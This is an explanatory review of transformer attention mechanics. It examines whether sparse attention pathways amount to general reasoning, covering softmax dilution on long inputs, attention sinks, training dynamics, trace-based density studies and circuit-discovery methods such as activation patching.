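# Whether sparse attention pathways in transformers support general reasoning

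## What attention is and what would count as reasoning

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers or close relatives. Their characteristic component is attention, which lets each token position draw information from earlier positions and selects those positions anew for each input. Often a few of these connections account for most of the effect on an answer, so a single network has, in effect, different wiring for each sentence. Researchers have traced some of these sparse pathways in detail. They disagree about whether the pathways carry out reasoning in any general sense or recombine fragments of the training text, partly because they use "sparse" and "reasoning" in several senses.

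### From tokens to a prediction

A model first looks up a vector for each token, a list of numbers whose length can range from hundreds in a small model to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the position's residual stream, a running total that every later component reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Whatever a component writes there stays available to later components unless one of them deletes it.

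The components come in layers, of which GPT-3 had 96. Each layer contains a set of attention heads, which copy information from some positions to others, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms each position separately without reading its neighbours. If h is the residual stream on entry, the layer computes h′ = h + Attn(h) and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′). Since every step is an addition, the final vector at a position equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the heads and MLPs along the way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call this view central to the study of model internals, because it lets researchers split a prediction into contributions from individual components. (The split ignores a rescaling step which, for a fixed input, roughly amounts to reweighting the contributions.)

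A head computes three vectors at each position by multiplying the residual stream by matrices fixed during training. The query encodes what information is relevant to the position, the key encodes what other positions' queries can match, and the value encodes the information to be passed on. The head compares the query at position i with the keys at i and all earlier positions, then converts the match scores into weights A(i, j) that sum to one (the formula is in the next section). It sums the values using these weights, r(i) = Σ A(i, j) v(j), and another fixed matrix maps the result into the residual stream at i. Elhage and colleagues stress that these operations separate cleanly, because the queries and keys determine where information comes from, while the values and output matrix determine what information is moved and how it is written at its destination.

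*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of how heads and MLPs divide the work. A head brings features for "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into the same position, and an MLP then has to combine them into a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. (A feature is a direction or unit inside the model that responds to a describable property of the input.) Recent models keep this division of labour but change the details. For example, Llama 3 lets groups of queries share keys and values, and DeepSeek-V3 sends each token through a few of many smaller MLPs.

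A forward pass is one run through all the layers. At the end of the pass, the model converts the residual stream at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The surrounding software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Within a pass, a head in layer 3 can read other positions only as layer 2 left them, so the number of layers limits how long a sequence of dependent steps can be. Generating text loosens that limit, because the token chosen after one pass becomes input to the next. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer, which later passes can then build on.

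### The computation as a graph

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) represents the forward pass as a graph whose nodes are token representations at successive layers and whose edges are the operations between them. An attention edge from position j to position i carries the representation at j after a fixed linear transformation, scaled by the attention weight. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers of 12 heads. On a sentence of 20 tokens, each head connects 210 pairs of positions, which makes 30,240 attention edges in total, not counting the MLPs.

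*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) divides the graph more finely, giving each head a separate node at every position and distinguishing the edges that carry queries, keys and values. Distinguishing the edges is useful because changing a key alters where a head reads, while changing a value alters only what it reads there. A pathway, or circuit, is a subgraph whose components and edges together produce a particular behaviour.

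All these edges exist on every run, but their strengths vary with the input. Training fixes the strength of the connection between two units in a traditional network, whereas in a transformer it fixes the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, and the weight between the ninth token and the third depends on the text. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) describes attention as a way to create dynamic connections. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) uses older terms for a related family of models, in which slow weights change only during training and program the fast weights anew as the input comes in.

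In a thought experiment by Elhage and colleagues, a model with attention heads and no MLPs is run twice. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second holds those patterns fixed. On the second run, the output scores are a linear function of the input tokens, or a weighted sum. Anything the model does beyond weighted sums therefore comes from how it computes its attention patterns, which determine where each head reads. In a two-layer model, the first layer's heads write into the streams from which the second layer computes its queries and keys, so the second layer's attention patterns can depend on an intermediate result as well as on the words themselves. Elhage and colleagues compared their one-layer models to look-up tables and their two-layer models to a program running an algorithm.

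Sparse connectivity means that a small share of the possible edges accounts for a given output. It describes a particular run or set of runs. A network can have it even if few of its trained weights are zero and no one designed its heads to skip positions.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

The claim that sparse attention pathways support general reasoning means that few edges matter for a given input, that those edges cause the answer, and that what they compute is general. Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

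An attention head can put nearly all its weight on one position without getting much information from it. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token frequently gets the largest weight in 98% of heads, although that token is often just a start marker. A common explanation is that the weights must sum to one, so a head with no relevant token to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the value vector at this position is 3 to 10 times smaller than a typical one in the same head. The attention pattern therefore looks extremely sparse, but the position with the most weight adds little to the head's output, and what it adds may be unrelated to the answer. The first token can still affect the output, however. *Contribution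 Weights* (2026) set its value vector to zero in Llama-8B, and the outputs of weakly contributing heads swung towards the direction of the meaningful tokens, which showed that the first token had been keeping them away from it. The attention weight alone reveals neither the small size of the first token's contribution nor this effect.

Better measures of importance narrow the gap but don't close it. Ferrando and Voita keep an edge if the vector it carries is close to the sum it feeds into, which accounts for values as well as weights. They tested this on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The resulting routes contained most of the heads that earlier researchers had found by activation patching, which replaces an internal value with its value from another run to see how the output changes. The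 routes also contained several heads that were active on practically every prompt. These generic heads dropped out when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the routes for a comparison prompt with three different names. The generic heads contribute to the prediction but don't explain why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John".

An edge can also causally affect the output without computing anything general. Elhage and colleagues found that heads in their one-layer models store three-token associations: an earlier token, the current token, and a next token that the pair makes more likely. Such a head can raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". But it stores the association in two factors, one linking "keep" to the current token ("in" or "at") and the other linking "keep" to the next token ("mind" or "bay"). A head that raises the probability of both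 correct phrases must therefore also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The pathway is short and its effect on the output follows directly from the weights, but its characteristic errors show that it is a compressed lookup table.

Generality does not require few edges either. To decide whether a list contains more As than Bs, a model has to process every item, and a head that spreads its weight evenly over the list is well suited to that. Whether sparse pathways generalize better is an empirical question, because the definitions don't guarantee that they do.

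### Pattern matching and its boundary

Critics often say that language models only match patterns, usually without saying what would count as doing something else. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) give a testable definition of pattern matching in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. They call two fragments of input functionally equivalent if swapping one for the other, with the rest of the input unchanged, never changed the answer in the training data. The data must contain at least k such swaps, where k sets how much evidence the learner needs. Coverage is the set of inputs that can be reached from a training example through a chain of these swaps. A model is pattern matching when it uses such swaps to generalize to inputs within coverage.

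Chang and colleagues work with functions of the form f2(f1(x1, x2), x3), in which the first step combines two tokens and the second combines the result with a third. Suppose, for illustration, that f1 is addition, f2 is multiplication, each number is one token, the training data contain only three examples, and one swap is enough evidence.

| Input (x1, x2, x3) | Answer | In the training data | Reachable by substitution |
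|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 3 | 21 | yes | yes |
| 1, 6, 3 | 21 | yes | yes |
| 2, 5, 4 | 28 | yes | yes |
| 1, 6, 4 | 28 | no | yes |
| 3, 4, 4 | 28 | no | no |
| 5, 2, 4 | 28 | no | no |

The pairs (2, 5) and (1, 6) gave the same answer when followed by 3. A learner can therefore treat them as interchangeable, turn the unseen input (1, 6, 4) into the familiar (2, 5, 4), and answer 28 without any notion of addition. This method fails on (3, 4, 4) because the pair (3, 4) never appears in the training data. The learner has no evidence that (3, 4) behaves like (2, 5), and no chain of swaps leads back to a known example. A learner that had worked out addition and multiplication would still answer 28.

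Coverage depends only on the training data, so researchers can compute it before they test any model. A right answer outside coverage shows that something other than substitution produced it, possibly luck, but a right answer inside coverage could come from either substitution or a real procedure. Nobody outside the developer can determine coverage for a commercial model, because the training data are largely unknown. This is why much of the clearest evidence comes from small models that researchers train themselves.

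Chang and colleagues name two kinds of generalization besides pattern matching. Property-based generalization uses a fact about a function that holds for all inputs. For example, a learner that knows addition is commutative can turn (5, 2, 4) into (2, 5, 4), even though no training example supports the swap. Shared-operator generalization reuses one operation in several places. If both steps were additions, a learner that used the same adder for both could apply in the second step a sum it had seen only in the first. Chang and colleagues do not regard the list as complete, and it is debatable where working out addition itself belongs. In their experiments, they filled f1 and f2 with random entries to rule out these other kinds of generalization. A model that fails outside coverage there has not failed at reasoning, because nobody could deduce an unseen entry in a random table.

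### The working meaning of general reasoning

Here, general reasoning means applying a procedure correctly to contents, combinations and lengths that pattern matching cannot handle. This definition covers only what a system can do, not whether it is conscious or resembles a person. Other definitions are in use, and some would change how the evidence is classified.

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, study combinations of operations, whereas Chang and colleagues study combinations of data. The operations include sorting a string, keeping only its vowels, and returning its most frequent letter. If the most frequent letter is a vowel, several orderings of these operations give the same result, so a sequence of steps that is new to a model may compute a function it has already seen. Pruthi and colleagues argue that a test should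 count as new only if the overall mapping from input to output is new. In their experiments, the scores of models trained only on final answers fell to near zero when the tests met that condition.

*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) surveys definitions of reasoning in the research literature and finds them unclear. Most are variants of thinking logically and systematically towards a conclusion. Højer argues that language models do not meet these definitions anyway, because a model only maps a bounded stretch of text to probabilities for the next token, and nothing in its training enforces logical consistency. The description is accurate, but it does not establish that conclusion. A pocket calculator also maps a bounded state to a next state, and it adds correctly. Whether a model reasons depends on the mechanism that produces the mapping. Højer more usefully proposes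 measuring how far a model's predictions shift when someone rewrites a problem without changing its logic.

Cognitive scientists have a similar criterion, role-filler independence: a relation such as "north of" should work the same way whatever things it relates. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested 142 people and 46 language models on everyday scenarios and found that neither group met it. People did better when Chicago was north of someone than when a painting was, and their overall accuracy was 71%. The model whose errors best matched theirs, gemma-4-12b, scored 61%, and disturbing its neurons showed that those sensitive to specific content were mainly responsible for the resemblance. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday reasoning in people and models is itself largely pattern matching. By this they mean any response cued by the whole content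 of a problem, which is a looser definition than substitution within coverage. The strongest models they tested complicate this conclusion, because DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, well above the human participants, and their answers resembled the human ones less.

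## How attention selects a few positions and how sparse the result is

An attention head scores every position it can read and converts the scores into weights using a function called softmax. Softmax gives high scores so much more weight than low ones that one position can receive nearly all of it. Every other position still receives some weight, however poor the match, so how concentrated the weight is also depends on the number of positions.

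### From scores to weights

The head scores position j for a token at position i by taking the dot product of the query at i and the key at j, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. It then divides the result by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector, because dot products tend to grow with d.

s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

Positions after i get a score of minus infinity, so the token at position i cannot attend to them. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of these exponentials over all positions m.

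A(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σ exp(s(i, m))

The head uses these weights to sum the values. Only differences between scores affect the weights, since adding 5 to every score multiplies every exponential by the same number, which cancels. A key whose score is 1 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times its weight, and a key whose score is 6 higher gets about 403 times.

If one of n keys scores 6 and the others score 0, softmax gives that key a weight of about 403 / (403 + n − 1), since e⁶ ≈ 403.

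| Positions | Weight of the matching key | Combined weight of the others | Lead needed for a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 9.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.996 | 13.7 |

The match is equally good in all three rows. At 1,000 positions, each of the 999 irrelevant keys has a weight of only about 0.0007, but together they take up about 0.7 of the total weight.

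The last column shows the lead g that would give the matching key a weight of 0.9. Setting exp(g) / (exp(g) + n − 1) equal to 0.9 gives exp(g) = 9(n − 1), so g = ln(9(n − 1)). The required lead grows slowly, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in length. But there is no particular reason to expect a head that learned to produce a lead of 6 on short texts to produce 13.7 on long ones.

Real texts are harder than this example because some irrelevant keys nearly match. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, the relevant key's score must exceed those of the near-matches by a margin that grows with the logarithm of the context length. Writing out intermediate steps does not remove this requirement by itself, because a later step can use the relevant fact only if some earlier step gave it a reasonable share of attention.

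Softmax never produces an exact zero, since e raised to any finite power is positive, although a computer may round a tiny weight to zero. Every position added to the input therefore takes a little weight from all the others. When researchers call softmax attention sparse, they mean that a few positions hold most of the weight. Whether the rest can be ignored depends on how many there are, as the middle row of the table shows.

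### Why sharp selection fades on longer inputs

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that this fading is unavoidable in a standard transformer if the input gets long enough. The paper calls a function sharp if its result depends on only a fixed number of inputs, however many there are. The maximum of a list is sharp because it equals one item, whereas the average depends on all of them.

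The proof starts from the fact that if all scores over n positions lie between a minimum and a maximum, no weight can exceed exp(maximum − minimum) / n. With fixed bounds on the scores, this ceiling falls towards zero as n grows, so the proof must also show that such bounds hold for every input length. A model has a finite vocabulary, so its starting vectors come from a finite set. MLPs are continuous functions and attention takes weighted averages, so the vectors stay within limits that don't depend on input length. The queries, keys and scores computed from them are therefore bounded too.

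The theorem does not specify how long an input has to be before the effect matters. That depends on the gap between the highest and lowest scores, which Veličković and colleagues measured while two of Google's open Gemma models processed a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the gap averaged 5.7 across heads and reached 14.8 in one of them. At 4,000 positions, a gap of 5.7 limits any single weight to about 0.07. A gap of 14.8 could give one token a weight of 0.9 among roughly 290,000 positions if every other key had the lowest score. Heads in the same model can therefore lose their sharpness at very different lengths.

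To see the effect on a task, Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with a single head on lists of up to 16 items. Each item had a random priority and one of ten class labels, and the network had to name the label of the highest-priority item. Accuracy was 98.6% on lists of 16, 53.8% on lists of 1,024 and 12.4% on lists of 16,384, close to the 10% expected from guessing. On short lists the head's weights looked like a clean implementation of "find the maximum", but the network had not learned that procedure by the standard of general reasoning used here, which includes new lengths.

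Diluted attention was probably only part of the problem. Veličković and colleagues also sharpened the weights on long lists by dividing the scores by a number below one, chosen according to how spread out the weights were. At 1,024 items, this raised accuracy only from 53.8% to 57.7%. Sharpening helps when the right item already has a high score but does harm when a wrong item has the highest, and they warn that such errors become more likely outside the training range.

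Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues observed both problems in a language model with 0.6 billion parameters (*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, 2026). They trained it to read 256 documents and a question, then write the code number of the document that answered the question. In tests on MS MARCO, a collection of search queries, the share of correct answers fell from 95.8% with 500 documents to 0.2% with 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens.

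They traced the failure to the 20th layer, where the model settles on its answer. With 500 documents, the right document supplied 0.91 of the layer's attention output, measured using the values as well as the weights. With 10,000 documents, it supplied 0.01. The size of the total output fell by only about a third, so the layer still wrote a large vector into the residual stream, but almost all of it came from irrelevant documents.

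Some heads located the right document even when the model failed to name it. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer ranked it first for 33% of questions, while the model answered 18.8% correctly. With 10,000 documents, the figure for the heads dropped to 8%, so the match scores themselves became unreliable. The task also became harder for other reasons, since a conventional search system built from the same base model, which compares one vector per document with the question, fell from 95.5% to 20.2%. Dilution can explain the gap between the two systems better than it can explain the whole decline.

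### Ways to keep attention sharp

Since the required lead grows with the logarithm of the input length n, one remedy is to make the scores grow at the same rate. If a model multiplies every score by c ln n, a lead of g becomes cg ln n, and its exponential is n^(cg). The matching key's weight is then roughly 1 / (1 + n^(1 − cg)). As the input gets longer, this weight stays near one half if cg equals 1 and approaches one if cg is greater than 1.

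Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, found the same growth rate using a different argument. In their simplified model, slower growth makes the tokens' vectors collapse towards a single direction, while faster growth stops the tokens from interacting meaningfully. Scaling by log n lies on the boundary between these outcomes, where attention remains sparse and responsive to content. Their result helps to justify the scaling already used in Qwen models and in YaRN, a method for letting models handle longer texts.

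In experiments, this kind of scaling recovers some of the accuracy lost on long inputs. With 10,000 documents, it raised the accuracy of Gollapudi and colleagues' model from 0.2% to roughly 17%, but the right document still received only about 2% of the attention weight in the 20th layer. Accuracy was slightly higher, at 18.8%, when later layers could attend only to the 256 documents that scored highest in a middle layer.

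Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, tested a much gentler correction on a 345-million-parameter model they had trained on texts of about 8,000 tokens. Without the correction, the entropy of the attention weights, a measure of their spread, rose steadily from 4.44 at 8,000 tokens to 7.07 at 64,000. This is equivalent to spreading the weight evenly over about 85 positions and then over nearly 1,200. The correction multiplied the queries by a factor that reached only 1.14 at 32,000 tokens, yet it halved the increase in entropy and largely restored the model's ability to find planted facts at that length.

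A single scaling rule may not suit every head, since some heads are useful because they average over many positions. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues for scaling each head differently for this reason. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) let each head of a language model learn its own scaling. The resulting patterns differed clearly between heads, and a simple logarithm described many of them poorly.

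Vasylenko and colleagues replace softmax with α-entmax, a family of functions that subtract a threshold from the scores and set everything below the threshold to exactly zero. In the example with one score of 6 and the rest 0, the version with α = 2 puts the threshold at 5. The matching key gets a weight of 1 and all the others get 0, whether there are 10 positions or 100,000. After training on sequences of 64 tokens, a model that used an adjustable form of entmax scored 95.3% at 65,000 tokens on a task that required it to look up items in a list. The threshold can also remove positions the model needs, which is why they made entmax adjustable.

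Giving most positions a weight of exactly zero keeps attention from being diluted, but a head must still select the right positions. Hu and colleagues compared two designs, HiLS and NSA (Native Sparse Attention), that divide the text into blocks and let each query read from a fixed number of them. In both, the entropy of attention hardly changed between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens. HiLS still found a planted fact 99% of the time at 512,000 tokens, while NSA found it 25% of the time at 32,000. At 64,000 tokens, at least one of HiLS's block rankings put the right block first for 98% of the facts, compared with 10% for NSA. NSA's attention remained sparse but increasingly selected irrelevant text.

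### Large weights with small effects

Each position contributes its attention weight multiplied by its value vector, after the output matrix has transformed that vector. A position with a large weight can therefore contribute less than one with a small weight if its transformed vector is much shorter. For example, a position with a weight of 0.8 and a transformed vector of length 1 contributes less than one with a weight of 0.1 and a transformed vector of length 10.

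The first token is the usual example of a position that receives large weights but has short value vectors. Researchers call it an attention sink because it absorbs weight whatever the text is about. A head that attends mostly to the sink writes little into the residual stream. For example, if the sink scores 6 and eight other keys score 0, the sink takes about 98% of the weight. If a new key scores 10, that key takes about 98% of the weight instead, and the head's output becomes large. The sink's score thus works like a threshold that a matching key's score must exceed.

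Some newer models have a built-in sink. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models add a learned constant, exp(b), to the softmax denominator, with no value vector attached. The weights on actual tokens can then sum to less than one, so a head can reduce its output when nothing matches without using the first token as a sink. Gollapudi and colleagues tried the same method to counter dilution, but their model's accuracy with 10,000 documents rose only to 2.5%. The constant can't cancel a sum over irrelevant tokens that keeps growing with the input.

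Small weights can also mislead, since a long tail of them can look negligible yet supply most of the output. The studies of whole models described below measure the vectors that heads write, which avoids both overestimating the sink and overlooking the tail.

### How sharp attention forms during training

A newly initialized head spreads its weight almost evenly, so training has to create any sharp selection. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, studied how this happens in a model small enough to analyse mathematically. The input is a sequence of T random vectors, each with d entries. The target is a fixed matrix W* multiplied by the last vector, so all the others are irrelevant. The model computes

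y = W Σ softmax(a)ₜ xₜ

and has to learn both the matrix W and the list of attention scores a.

During training, the error barely changes for a long time and then drops suddenly. Zucchet and colleagues explain this with two quantities: w, which measures how far W has moved towards W*, and g, the lead of the last position's score over the others. Both start at zero. Near the start they change at these rates:

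dw/dt = (1 + g) / (T√d)

dg/dt = w / (T√d)

The lead g can't begin to grow until w has grown, because attending to the right vector reduces the error only if the model can already make some use of it. But w grows slowly, because the right vector makes up only 1/T of the mixture the model receives. Once both have grown a little, each speeds up the other, and the error falls abruptly.

Apart from a logarithmic factor, the length of the plateau is proportional to T√d, so it doubles when the sequence is twice as long or the vectors have four times as many entries. Simulations matched this closely. A two-layer transformer with ordinary attention also showed a plateau and a sudden drop on a task where the relevant position varied and was identified by a marker. Its plateau grew somewhat more slowly with sequence length than the formula predicts, and considerably faster with vector size.

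Zucchet and colleagues then tested a task closer to language. The model reads a list of paired tokens followed by the first token of one pair, and must supply its partner. Transformers usually solve this with attention heads in two layers, and the heads in both layers must attend to very few positions. The two attention patterns formed at the same time. Doubling the number of pairs made them take almost five times as long to form. A larger vocabulary also delayed them, though less steeply.

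Repetition shortened the plateau before the ability appeared. When the relevant token appears B times in one sequence, attention spread evenly across the sequence gives it B times as much weight, and the predicted plateau is B times shorter. Repeating the same token across many training examples also helps. The model quickly learns what to do with that token, which lets training shift attention to the right position, and the sharper attention then speeds up learning for all the other tokens. In the pairing task, repetition within a sequence made the ability appear up to four times sooner, and repetition across examples up to twice as soon.

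Repetition also raised the risk that the model would learn a shortcut. If the queried token often appears several times in the list, the model can do well by choosing its most frequent partner, without matching anything. Models trained with heavy repetition learned quickly on their training data but did worse on lists without repeats, although some improved late in training. Less diverse data thus sped up the formation of sparse attention but gave worse results in the long run. A sharp attention pattern, even one that appears suddenly, doesn't show that the model has learned the general procedure.

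These results come from small models, and the mathematical analysis covers a head whose scores don't depend on the tokens. Zucchet and colleagues also point out that networks without attention can improve suddenly during training. Sparse attention is one plausible cause of abrupt gains in large models, but it is unclear how many it explains.

### How many edges a prediction needs

A head may attend to only a few positions while the model as a whole still depends on a great many heads and positions. Counting them requires looking at the entire graph of connections. Ferrando and Voita's information flow routes method does this with only one forward pass, whereas activation patching requires many additional runs. The search starts from the final vector at the last position and scores each edge that feeds into it. It keeps the edges that score above a threshold, moves to the nodes they came from,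 and repeats these steps back towards the input.

Kervadec, Lysova and largely the same colleagues adapted this method in two studies, with opposite results. *Sparse or Dense?* (January 2026) concluded that language models generally compute densely, while *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (May 2026) reported pervasive sparsity.

| | January 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 13, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters | 10, with 7 to 14 billion parameters |
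| Text | 5,000 Wikipedia passages of about 20 words | 5,000 Wikipedia passages of about 40 words |
| Score of an edge | Size of the vector it carries | That size as a share of all the vectors entering the same node |
| Search | Keep every connected edge above a threshold | Keep adding the best available edge until a budget runs out |
| Edges that recover the most likely token | About 30% (in OLMo2-7B) | About 0.1% |

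Both studies call the selected part of the graph a trace. To test a trace, the researchers set every other edge to zero, run the model again and compare its probabilities for all possible next tokens with the original ones. They measure the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. It is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when no token has a nonzero probability in both.

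In January, the error fell roughly linearly as traces grew, with no point at which a small core suddenly reproduced the prediction. Kervadec and colleagues took this as a challenge to the search for small circuits inside language models. In May, using a procedure they named s-Trace, they found that the error instead dropped steeply as the trace grew from 0.01% to 1% of the edges. About 0.1% of the edges was enough to recover the most likely next token, and about 1% recovered the top candidates, up to a combined 40 to 60% of the probability. Recovering much more of the distribution took about ten times as many edges.

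The May study doesn't discuss the earlier verdict, but the difference in scoring may explain it. Vectors in later layers tend to be larger because the residual stream accumulates what earlier layers add. Suppose an early node receives vectors of sizes 2 and 0.2, and a late node receives one of size 50 and many of size 5. A single threshold low enough to keep the early vector of size 2 must also keep all the late ones of size 5, even though the early vector makes up 91% of what its node receives and each of those late ones only a small percentage. The January search would have had to include many minor late edges before it reached the important early ones.

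The s-Trace score compares each edge with its direct competitors, so the early edge ranks first. Consistent with this, in traces that keep 0.1% of the graph, about 80% of the selected edges lie in the early and early-middle layers.

The May result is stronger evidence because finding a small trace shows that one exists for that output and test, while a failed search may have missed one. A better search might find even smaller traces. Kervadec and colleagues also ran the reverse test, deleting the selected attention and MLP edges and keeping the rest of the graph. The predictions broke down once the deleted trace exceeded about 0.01% of the graph, so the model couldn't easily route around the missing edges.

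Whether computation is sparse depends on which output one wants to reproduce. A tiny share of the edges can recover the top token, but reproducing the full probability distribution takes a much larger part of the model. On a 100-token input, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 5 million edges, so even 0.1% of them is about 5,000, far more than a person could easily interpret one by one.

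The percentages also depend on text length, because the number of possible attention edges grows with the square of the number of tokens. These edges make up over 99% of the full graph but only about half of the 0.1% trace. If the number of useful edges doubled when the text doubled in length, their share would halve even though the model had not become more selective.

For a random pair of passages, about half of the components that appeared in either of the smallest traces appeared in both. In Qwen3-14B, a fifth of the components accounted for 80% of the selected edges. Some of the selected heads and MLPs are therefore part of a core that the model uses for text in general, though a head that appears in both traces may read from different positions each time.

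That core may perform fairly simple computation. In every model, predictions of common words needed fewer edges than predictions of rare ones, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.45. Traces also tended to be larger when the model was less certain of the next token, though this relationship was weaker. Both patterns had appeared in January under the old search method, so they don't depend on how the new one ranks edges. Kervadec and colleagues suggest that the sparsest traces are sufficient for shallow statistics, such as word frequency, while less predictable words require more of the network.

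The method has weaknesses that could make the numbers too high or too low. A large vector may not be important, because two large vectors pointing in opposite directions can cancel out. Setting edges to zero also puts the model into states it never encounters in normal use, which can break a computation for reasons unrelated to the missing information. Kervadec and colleagues got consistent results when they removed attention edges before the softmax, so that the remaining weights still summed to one. They did not try replacing the edges with average values, a common alternative.

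More importantly for reasoning, the main experiments tested next-word prediction on Wikipedia text, where much of the prediction relies on grammar, common phrases and familiar names. Neither study measured how many edges a model needs when the next token depends on adding two numbers or combining two facts. The larger traces for rare and uncertain words suggest that the 0.1% figure may not carry over to such tasks.

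## How pathways are found and how far the findings can be trusted

A large vector on an edge is evidence, but not proof, that the edge matters, because another vector may cancel it or it may be unrelated to the answer. To find out what an edge contributes, researchers change the value it carries and observe the output. They can do this precisely because they have access to every number inside the model. The results are harder to interpret because they depend on what replaces the original value, how other components respond, and which texts the researchers test.

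### Why attention maps are not enough

After transformers came into use, researchers drew their attention weights as maps, with lines from each token to the tokens it attends to. Barez and colleagues describe a dispute that followed over whether these weights explain what a model does, citing Jain and Wallace (2019) and Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019). *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how the field then moved from visualizing heads to intervening on them, which can establish cause and effect.

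A large weight on an attention map can move very little information, as attention sinks show. The map also labels each position with its token, but a head reads the residual stream there, which may contain information from other positions. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had read from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written features for Zambia into the position of "a". The later head was apparently responding to a mismatch between countries, though on a map its attention to "a" looks like noise. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

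### Activation patching

Activation patching requires two prompts that differ in a way that changes the right answer. For example, the clean prompt could be the earlier "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Changing its second "John" to "Mary" gives an altered prompt, for which the right answer is "John" instead of "Mary". The procedure has three runs, which Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe as follows:

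1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store all the internal values.
2. Run it on the altered prompt and store those values too.
3. Run it on one prompt again, but replace the output of one component with its stored value from the other prompt. Everything after that component then proceeds as usual.

Researchers often measure the effect by the logit difference, which here is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Raising both scores equally does not change the difference, so this measure isolates the choice between the two names. The numbers below are invented to show the calculation for one attention head.

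| Run | Score for "Mary" | Score for "John" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 15.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Altered prompt | 12.0 | 15.0 | −3.0 |
| Altered prompt, with the head's clean output | 14.0 | 13.4 | 0.6 |
| Clean prompt, with the head's altered output | 14.5 | 12.5 | 2.0 |

The gap between the first two runs is 6. Inserting this head's clean output into the altered run raises the difference by 3.6, or 60% of the gap. Inserting its altered output into the clean run lowers the difference by only 1, or 17%. If the components' effects simply added up, the two percentages would match. Both tests are needed to show that the head's output is enough to change the preferred name but largely unnecessary, perhaps because another head compensates.

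The altered prompt also determines which components the test can find. Both prompts above should be completed with a name, so a component that makes the model produce some name will supply much the same information in each, and swapping its output will have little effect. The test finds components that help the model choose between Mary and John.

When researchers patch a whole component, every later component that reads its output sees the change. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, contrast this with edge patching, which changes what only one later component receives. This is possible because each component's input is a sum of earlier outputs. If x is the input to the receiving component and o is the sender's output, the patched input is

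x′ = x − o(clean) + o(altered)

and all other components still receive o(clean). For an attention head, researchers can make the swap separately for the query, key or value. Isolating whole chains of edges is more precise still, but the number of chains grows exponentially with the number of layers.

### Automated search and its shortcut

Researchers needed months of manual patching to find the more complicated of the first circuits in language models. Automated methods now do much of the search. ACDC, a method from 2023, starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output, one edge at a time. It replaces the edge's value with the value from an altered prompt. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge; otherwise, it restores it. The remaining edges form the circuit.

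This is slow, since GPT-2 small has roughly 32,500 edges even in a graph that ignores token positions. A faster method, edge attribution patching, estimates the effect of each replacement from a gradient, which measures how much a small change in a component's input would change the output:

estimated effect = (o(altered) − o(clean)) · gradient at x

The method scores every edge at once, using two forward passes to get the outputs and one backward pass to get the gradients. Information flow routes take even less compute, but they don't estimate the effect of a replacement.

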